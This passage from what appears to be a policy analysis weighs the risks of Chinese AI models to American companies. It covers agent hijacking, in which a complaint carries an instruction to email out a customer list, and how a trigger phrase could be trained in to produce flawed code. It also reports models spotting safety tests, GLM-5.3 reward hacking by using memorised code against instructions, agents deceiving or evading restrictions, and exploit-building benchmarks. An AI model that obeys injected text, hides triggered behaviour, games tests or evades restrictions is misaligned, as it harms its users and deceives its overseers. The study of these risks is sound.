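The dispute over export controls is better evidence because the companies and the government seem to want different things. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that companies warned regulators tighter rules would limit the adoption of Chinese AI abroad. Officials worried about losing valuable technology and about how powerful models could be misused. If Beijing's overriding aim were to make Americans dependent, it would probably encourage downloads for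 some years, until switching became harder than DoorDash says it is. Instead, it began considering limits while most users could still switch easily.

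## What a Chinese model might do to the company that runs it

A Chinese model may harm the company using it, even if the company could easily replace it. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) argue that a company adopting a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. The company might expose customers' data to China, pass on answers slanted towards Beijing's views, or deploy code with flaws that an attacker could use. Hosting the model in the United States greatly reduces the risk to data but does little about slanted answers or flawed code, because both can come from the model's weights.

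### Where the data goes

Questions typed into DeepSeek's app go to DeepSeek's servers. According to its own policy, the company stores all user data in mainland China, as Huot-Marchand reported in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (2025). Chinese intelligence laws let the Communist Party obtain data from companies based in the country, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. The furniture retailer would expose its customers' names, addresses and complaints in the same way if it used an API hosted in China.

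The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) made four findings, on data exposure, propaganda, distillation and restricted Nvidia chips. The first was that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government had designated a Chinese military company. The report's summary describes how Chinese agencies could get the data but gives no case in which they did. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out that American models also take in users' data and that their developers don't explain how they use it. That is a fair criticism of closed models in general, but American developers don't have to comply with Chinese intelligence law.

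According to IANS, the committees accept that Airbnb substantially reduces this risk by using American servers. The weights can't open a network connection, so any connection would have to come from the software that loads them. Engineers can usually inspect that software and block the server from contacting outside addresses. They should also check the file format, because files in some older weight formats can contain programs that run when opened.

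This protection weakens once a company turns the model into an agent that can read and send messages. An attacker could send the retailer a complaint that includes an instruction to email the customer list to a certain address. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the complaint as one stream of tokens, so it may follow the attacker's instruction. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

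The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, staged such attacks in a simulated environment in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those built on leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent out users' login details. In one set of tests, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

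Anyone could carry out such an attack, and running the model on American servers would not prevent it. The weakness may be shrinking, since CAISI (2026) found in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. American agents are not safe either. The security researcher Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) says that nobody knows how to completely secure an agent that reads text from outsiders.

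### Official narratives in the answers

CAISI also tested DeepSeek's models for political bias, comparing them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American ones.

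The difference was smaller in English. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones agreed with misleading talking points, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. An American company whose customers write in English would see a gap of two or three percentage points, and only on questions about China.

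In December 2025 CAISI published a similar test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones. In Chinese, Kimi scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

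That result fits poorly with the claim in CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) that Chinese systems become more ideologically aligned with every new model. Kimi K2 Thinking came out more than five months after R1-0528 and was no more censored. Two models from different companies can't establish a trend, and the government has since published little that would help. CAISI said its GLM-5.2 assessment aimed to examine capabilities, security and safeguards, not political narratives.

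Other tests have produced much higher figures. In its 2025 report, the Select Committee said that DeepSeek censored or misrepresented 85% of its answers on politically sensitive issues. CAISI counted agreement with particular talking points, while the committee also counted omissions, which are harder for readers to notice. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a study in which Chinese models gave shorter answers than Western models, disputed the premises of questions, and left out or invented key facts.

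CEIAS also describes a 2025 study that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. Those topics are closer to Airbnb's business, since a guest might ask its assistant about a trip to Taiwan or Tibet. Most complaints about refunds or late deliveries don't involve Chinese politics. A bank has more reason to worry, because its analysts might ask a model about risk in the Chinese property market.

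American companies often change the models they download, so it matters whether the bias survives those changes. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese base models, and found none completely free of "information guidance", the party's practice of steering opinion through what it tells people as well as what it withholds. Some developers had removed DeepSeek's refusals, but their models still gave guided answers. The study was qualitative, so it shows that bias can survive fine-tuning but not how often it does. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that a Ugandan chatbot fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's preferred narratives and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

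CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, got a different result with distillation. It trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then tested both models with 152 pairs of prompts, each containing one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. AI models from four American laboratories graded the answers. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed. The new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", as Albergotti reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026).

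CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It had designed the new model for financial calculations, so the answers the model learned from may have included few about Uyghurs. Unlike CTGT, Airbnb and Anysphere trained the Chinese weights further, as the Ugandan developers did, so the evidence on fine-tuning is more relevant to them.

American models repeat Chinese official narratives too, though less often in CAISI's tests. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, questioned four American chatbots and DeepSeek, and several of the five gave answers that matched the party's framing, according to iHLS's *AI Models Unintentionally Amplify Chinese State Narratives, New Report Finds*. One likely cause is text from Chinese state media in training data. According to Fortune (2026), a *Nature* paper found that about three million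 Chinese-language documents in a training dataset, less than 2% of its Chinese text, overlapped with state-coordinated media. Neither that paper nor a second study Fortune discusses showed that Beijing had deliberately manipulated OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's or Meta's models.

### Less secure code for sensitive subjects

The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. Bot Mutiny, which reports this, does not name the researchers, but the description fits CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights, without any filters DeepSeek might apply in its app.

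The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and began each prompt by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added a detail that had nothing to do with the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 versions of the opening and ran each combination five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another AI model rated the security of each program from 1 to 5. A person checked 85 of the ratings and found that the rating model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

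R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no added detail, and 27.2% of the time when the opening said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. R1 gave 250 responses to each version of the opening, so it wrote 68 vulnerable programs with the Tibet version, compared with about 48 without the added detail.

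With so many versions, one or two differences of that size could appear by chance. The broader pattern is more convincing, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) all led to significantly less secure code. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. Before some of these refusals, R1 had produced a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning.

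CrowdStrike also tried a longer request for a website connected with Uyghurs. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an admin page, but the site did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the admin page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced less serious flaws.

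CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. CrowdStrike suggests that this training could have led R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative behaviour in general, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

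The study's main gap is its comparison with other models. CrowdStrike reports how often two Western models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt had no added details, but not how they responded to the Tibet prompt. Lawfare could only assume that they did better.

In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared the code each model wrote with and without a statement that the code was for a US government agency. With the statement, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%, and the scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20% and 5%. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

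In its press release, Booz Allen (2026) called all three increases significant, but a 5% rise could easily be chance in a test of this size. The researchers scored code from only 1,016 of their 3,389 test runs, according to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*. The appendix also says that the Chinese models refused every request to help US agencies with work directed against China, but its chart shows no model refusing more than 80% of them. Booz Allen recommends a ban on Chinese models and could gain from one, because it sells AI testing and does much of its business with the US government.

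The 130% result for Qwen3-Coder is large enough to justify repeating the test independently, which anyone with the weights could try. The result for Kimi K2.5 is reassuring for Cursor's customers, because Anysphere built Composer 2 on that model. But Composer 2 needs its own test, because Anysphere's later training could have changed how the model responds.

Using an American base model doesn't necessarily remove the problem. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It showed much the same pattern as R1, often in a more extreme form. Distillation can therefore pass unwanted behaviour from one model to another, although CTGT found that it did not pass on censorship in the case it examined.

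### Why ordinary tests can miss a trigger

The effect CrowdStrike found was probably accidental, but a developer could produce a similar one on purpose by adding training examples in which a chosen phrase comes before flawed code. The model would learn to write flawed code after that phrase and good code the rest of the time. A buyer could not find this rule by reading the model, because training spreads it across billions of numbers.

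Testing is also unlikely to reveal such a rule. If the phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of using it. The model would get normal scores on public benchmarks because none of their questions would contain the phrase.

A weak effect is hard to detect even if the tester guesses the right subject. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, a tester would need about 400 programs written for Tibet and 400 written without mentioning it. Booz Allen says most companies run each prompt only once when testing a model before buying it. It also found that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws in the Chinese models' code.

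Later training may not remove a trigger. In an experiment published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. The researchers later detected it from the models' internal activity, but they could check whether this method worked only because they had planted the behaviour themselves. Nobody outside DeepSeek or Alibaba can check a detection method against those companies' models in the same way.

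Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several leading Chinese models could also recognise safety tests and adjust their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of this ability, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. American developers have reported the same tendency in their own models.

Investigators can learn something from a model's written reasoning. Booz Allen found a case in which MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the code anyway, with more errors than usual. The final answer didn't mention the rule. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, and a trigger might not appear in it.

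No current method can show that a model has no hidden triggers. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, and Smalley reports that the committees want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. Such tests can catch common problems and make rare ones less likely to go unnoticed. Open weights make them easier to repeat, since the developer of a closed model can change it between tests or give different customers different versions.

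### No known planted backdoor

Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor in a released model. Albergotti wrote in July that there had never been solid evidence for officials' fears of hidden backdoors. Booz Allen reported that the models it tested did not insert backdoors into the code they wrote, and said it had no proof that the flaws it found were intentional. Detection methods are poor, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule out a well-hidden trigger.

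A developer would also take a considerable risk by planting one. It can't recall published weights, so anyone who found the trigger, even years later, could demonstrate it publicly. The discovery would damage the developer's sales abroad and alarm its Chinese customers, including the military units that have asked for the same families of models. But Chinese law could make it hard for a company to refuse a state order, and a trigger aimed at a few American targets might never be found.

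Many of the known weaknesses look more like poor workmanship than sabotage. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Only four received a better rating. A government that wanted to keep such flaws for its own use would have little reason to let a state institute publicise them.

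American developers could plant triggers by the same method, and their training can also have unintended side effects. But Beijing has more power over Chinese developers and more reason to target American companies. How much this matters depends on who uses the model. A furniture retailer that uses a Chinese model to draft replies to complaints is an unlikely target, but a defence contractor whose programmers use one to write government software is a much more attractive target, and its prompts are more likely to contain words that would set off a trigger.

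## What attackers and defenders can do with freely available models

The committees' fifth finding is that the risks of Chinese models grow as the models become more capable. In cybersecurity, some of those risks affect companies that have never used a Chinese model, because a criminal group can download the weights as easily as Airbnb can and use the model to look for ways into other people's computers.

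### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The developer of a closed model can see the requests that reach its servers. It can refuse those that look like preparation for an attack, suspend the accounts that sent them, and fix a safeguard when somebody finds a way round it. It can also decide who gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

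A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these powers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that people can copy the weights, share them and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. Alibaba therefore has no control over a copy of Qwen, whether Airbnb or an intruder is running it.

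Zhipu said it had given its newest model, GLM-5.3, several layers of protection. Baptista and Chen reported in August that these included screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only if the server's operator chooses to use them. The effects of training stay in the weights, but testers found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak and cheap to remove.

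Anyone who runs a private copy still needs a machine with enough memory. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up about 320 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Attackers can rent suitable machines or hijack someone else's. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

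### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

Zhipu, the company whose alleged military ties the committees describe, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Zhipu nonetheless called the model's cyber abilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), though researchers usually use that word for skills a developer did not set out to teach.

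Zhipu gave defenders a short head start by letting selected security partners try the model for two weeks before it published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. By contrast, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April and limited it to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Those defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at building exploits.

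### Tests of exploit building

An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into or take over a system. To measure how well GLM-5.3 builds exploits, researchers have mostly used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Each task concerns a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A program runs the model's submission and awards up to 16 points. An exploit earns all 16 if it lets the attacker run any code on the target.

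CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind leading American systems. The model scored about 9.8 points on ExploitBench, or 61%.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same benchmark. Kimi scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. CAISI counted the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3 and may not have done the same for the earlier models, so some of the rise since July could be due to a difference in scoring.

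Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). That difference could easily be chance. On 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program's execution in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

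Anthropic also had an expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of the expert's attention. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and makes its money from closed models, so it gains if customers or politicians see a free rival as dangerous. But on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body with no model to sell, reported similar ability. It gave each model one attempt at each ExploitBench task. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the benchmark's highest level in eight tasks, Opus 4.8 in one and GLM-5.2 in none.

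Four weeks earlier, the Japanese institute had reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but Zhipu had already released the successor. Even careful official assessments of open-weight models can go out of date within weeks.

### Tests of complete attacks

A working exploit may get an intruder into one program on one machine. To steal a company's customer records, the intruder usually has to find them, move between machines and recover when something fails. Testers measure this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

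AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

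UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network used for testing had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. A bank with a competent security team would be a harder target.

Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 in October on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose its own route, carry out steps that depended on one another and try again after failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none. This is a generous measure, since a scenario counts as completed after one success, however often the model fails.

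OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, although the scenarios were not identical. The table compares the four main tests of GLM-5.3.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 9.8 of 16 points | About four months behind leading American systems in overall cyber ability |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, 410 attempts | 50 complete exploits | Mythos Preview: 56 |
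| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one attempt per task | 8.34 of 16 points | Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |
| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks | 3 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |

GLM-5.3 looks almost equal to the best American models in Anthropic's test and far behind in Irregular's. This is partly because Anthropic compared it with a model from April, while Irregular used the newer GPT-6 Astra. The tests also involve different tasks, and a model can be good at turning a known flaw into an exploit but still fail partway through a long attack.

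### Why the scores disagree

In Zhipu's most prominent result, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. In a typical task, the model gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. noze therefore cautions that the benchmark does not measure how well a model discovers vulnerabilities. A model searching unfamiliar software gets no description and may find nothing.

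Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* comes closer to measuring discovery. Semgrep, which sells tools for checking code, found that roughly 70% to 90% of the flaws that GLM-5.3 and some similarly priced models reported were real, but the models caught only 13% to 17% of the flaws present. In a program with 100 flaws, a model that finds 15 of them and is right 80% of the time would produce about 19 reports, four of them false alarms, and miss 85 flaws.

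A model that finds 15 of 100 flaws is more useful to an attacker than to a defender. An attacker may need only one of those flaws to break in, while a defender who fixes all 15 still has a system with 85 flaws.

A model can also score higher by remembering code from its training. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by providing an early clue and sometimes by confirming what the model had already found. A model that remembers the original code can spot what someone has changed, but it has no such help with a company's private software. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, because its flaws and some of the analyses and repairs are public. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so this doesn't make GLM-5.3's results unusually doubtful.

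The test settings can matter even more. In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, compared with its predecessor's 2.80. According to the records, it had never submitted anything to the scoring program in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was handled, and its average rose to 8.34. They could not tell how much each change had contributed. If they had published the first result, readers would have concluded that Zhipu's new model was nearly useless for building exploits.

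Attackers can also try different settings for as long as they like. The Japanese institute therefore warns against treating a low score as proof that an open-weight model lacks an ability. AISI says its method probably understates slightly what open models can do, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from each one. ExploitBench, however, runs V8 by itself, without the other barriers in a real browser, so even a perfect score would not mean that the model could take over a visitor's computer.

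### Whether the six-month lag has ended

The committees write that the assumption of a six-month Chinese lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months can't confirm or refute that claim because it describes general ability and averages over several years, so the cyber tests are a better guide.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
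|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's cyber assessment | Leading American systems | About 4 months |

AISI's short tasks are 70 separate problems, ranging in difficulty from those suited to someone with a little technical training to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. CAISI independently found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, which also gives a lag of four months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber ability has clearly narrowed.

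The evidence on long attacks is weaker and less favourable to the committees. AISI's figure of nearly seven months comes from a small number of simulated networks, on which DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier. Irregular says GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3 came out. The two models may not have completed the same scenarios, so this doesn't establish an eight-month lag, but it gives no sign that the lag for long attacks has fallen below six months.

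The committees are therefore right about exploits and short tasks, where four months is the best estimate, but nobody has shown that a six-month lag has ended for complete attacks. Readers could also take their wording to mean that Chinese models have caught up, which no test has shown. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before attackers have similar tools. By its figures, that time has shrunk from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Many organisations take longer than four months to replace old software.

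### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who visited Chinese laboratories in the spring, looked for signs of harm after GLM-5.3 had been freely available for more than a month. Blanco reports that he wrote on 6 October that there was little public evidence of any change. Lambert thinks the world would have been more or less fine, though with more incidents, if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview. He concedes that he has much to learn about cybersecurity and that the answer will take years to become clear.

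Lambert points out that closed models appear in most publicly documented attacks involving AI, which is a fair objection to treating them as safe. But this is partly because developers can more easily see attacks made with closed models. Anthropic can study its customers' requests and publish what it finds, whereas Zhipu can't see what happens on a private copy of GLM-5.3. A victim may find the intruder's software and still be unable to tell which model wrote it.

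Investigators have linked breaches of South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 to a tool powered by DeepSeek, which comes closer to the evidence that Lambert found lacking. The link does not by itself show that the breaches depended on open weights, because such a tool can use DeepSeek's own API instead of a private copy of the model. Judging the model's part in the breaches would also require knowing which steps it carried out and whether the attackers could have managed them with ordinary hacking software.

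In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects the everyday work of criminal groups to change most. These groups already buy stolen access and hacking tools from one another, and most are not held back by any single task. A privately run model could help with many tasks at once, letting one person supervise several attacks. If Saxe is right, the first sign would be a rise in fairly ordinary break-ins, which would be hard to trace to any particular model.

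Privacy matters more to criminals than low prices do. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the comparable closed models. The Japanese institute put the cost of all 41 ExploitBench tasks with GLM-5.3 at $679, or about $85 for each of the eight that reached the highest level. Someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars can afford either kind of model, but has a strong reason to prefer one whose developer isn't monitoring its use.

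### What defenders gain

Defenders can download the same weights. Zhipu argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, instead of depending on a few companies that sell closed models. Alongside GLM-5.3, it released OpenVuln, a service that scans codebases for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

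Zhipu says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that some were about 40 years old. This is the developer's own count, and a model can produce many more reports than there are real flaws. According to noze, the CyberGym researchers checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. Someone has to check each report, and the volunteers who maintain many open-source projects have little time to spare.

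In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on closed American models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to defend itself. The DeepLearning.AI commentary *when guardrails go wrong* presents the case as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

An open model has two advantages in such an emergency. Investigators have to show the model malicious code and commands, and a closed model's safeguards may block these requests because they resemble an attack. The evidence may also contain passwords and customers' data, which investigators would rather not send to another company. Developers of closed models can reduce the first problem by approving security teams in advance, but a team that has not registered may not have time to get approval during an attack.

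The case shows the value of having a capable model on one's own machines. It doesn't show that the model had to be Chinese, though in July an American company would have struggled to find an equally good open-weight model made in the United States. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

Test results for open models can also help defenders decide what to repair first. Security teams usually have more known flaws than they can fix, so they rank them by severity and by signs that attackers are using them. The Japanese institute suggests also considering whether a freely available model has built a working exploit for the flaw. A team would then check whether it runs the affected version of the software and whether outsiders can reach it. The institute did not test whether this improves decisions. The idea has some urgency because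 an exploit for a publicly known flaw cost $20.40 to build in Anthropic's tests.

### What an American company's choice would change

If every American company deleted its Chinese models, criminals would still have GLM-5.3. The furniture retailer would face the same attackers whether it drafted its replies with Qwen, with Amazon's Ergo or by hand. A boycott would also take little money from the developers, since companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash pay them nothing. The danger from hackers is a reason to install security updates faster and to debate which models developers should publish, but it matters little when a company chooses a model for customer service.

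American hosting companies have more influence because they can screen requests, keep records and close accounts when attackers rent access to GLM-5.3 from them. The most determined attackers would run their own copies, but many criminals would rather not manage several expensive processors. A host that offers the model without these checks lets those criminals use it as conveniently as a closed model, but with little of the supervision.

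A company's choice of model does affect how its own AI agents behave. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score while breaking the rules of the task. A company that checked only the answers would have thought the model was working well. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it more access or independence, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results.

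Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, hidden failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents built on Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. It found no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control on their own. Agents at some American companies had, so a company can't avoid the problem just by choosing an American model.

Hacking ability also makes a hijacked agent more dangerous. If an outsider takes over the retailer's support assistant by sending it a message, the outsider can use the model's hacking ability from inside the retailer's network. The assistant doesn't need that ability to answer complaints about late deliveries. The retailer would be safer with a small model that can do little more than write polite replies, running on a server with no access to the payment system.

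A large company that checks its code with Chinese models could switch to the closed American models that lead Semgrep's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and might find more flaws. But it would pay more and would have to send its code to another company's servers. The volunteers who maintain free software would find the higher price harder to afford, and American companies depend on much of that software.

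## Building American models and tracing the ones in use

A company is more likely to give up a Chinese model if it has a good American replacement, and it can't replace a model it doesn't know it has. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee sort their twelve recommendations into five groups. The first two, "Build the American Alternative" (about one page) and "Know What Is Running" (about three pages), address these problems.

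### An American open-weight initiative

The chairmen want the Trump administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing, according to The Jerusalem Post. They also want the president to direct agencies to use the developers' products, arguing that this would make private companies more confident in those products.

The federal government already shares some computing through a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which has given researchers time on public and donated machines since January 2024. House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists the CREATE AI Act in a package the committee approved in June 2026. The act would put the resource into law. The resource mainly serves academic research, so a company that wanted to train a large commercial model would need a different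 arrangement or would compete with scientists for the same machines.

The ATOM Project, Nathan Lambert's campaign for American open models, has called for laboratories with at least 10,000 advanced processors. At $2 per processor-hour, renting that many would cost about $175 million a year. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million processor-hours for V3's final training run, which 10,000 processors could supply in about 12 days. Developers would spend most of the year on experiments, failed attempts and later versions, which account for much of the cost of a good model.

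| Effort | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Full National AI Research Resource, as a federal task force planned it in 2023 | Congress | $2.6 billion over six years |
| Open models for science at Ai2, a non-profit laboratory, announced in August 2025 | National Science Foundation and Nvidia | $152 million over five years |
| Reflection AI's funding round, October 2025 | Private investors | $2 billion |
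| Arcee AI's Trinity models, up to January 2026 | The company | About $20 million |

The 10,000 processors alone would cost nearly six times the Ai2 project's annual funding of about $30 million. But Arcee built a 400-billion-parameter model on a much smaller budget, so the government could support several modest projects for the price of one large laboratory.

Developers also need training data. Few universities could afford $300,000 for a single environment in which a model can practise. The House Science Committee says it voted 29–0 for a bill that would have NIST write voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare their datasets for AI training. The bill would make existing federal data easier to use, but it wouldn't pay for practice environments.

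The terms of release may matter as much as the money. In November 2025 The ATOM Project counted around 20 laboratories releasing high-quality models in the United States, about as many as in China. Many of the American laboratories released smaller models under more restrictive licences, which reduced their influence. The government could make a permissive licence a condition of using its computers and ask for models in several sizes.

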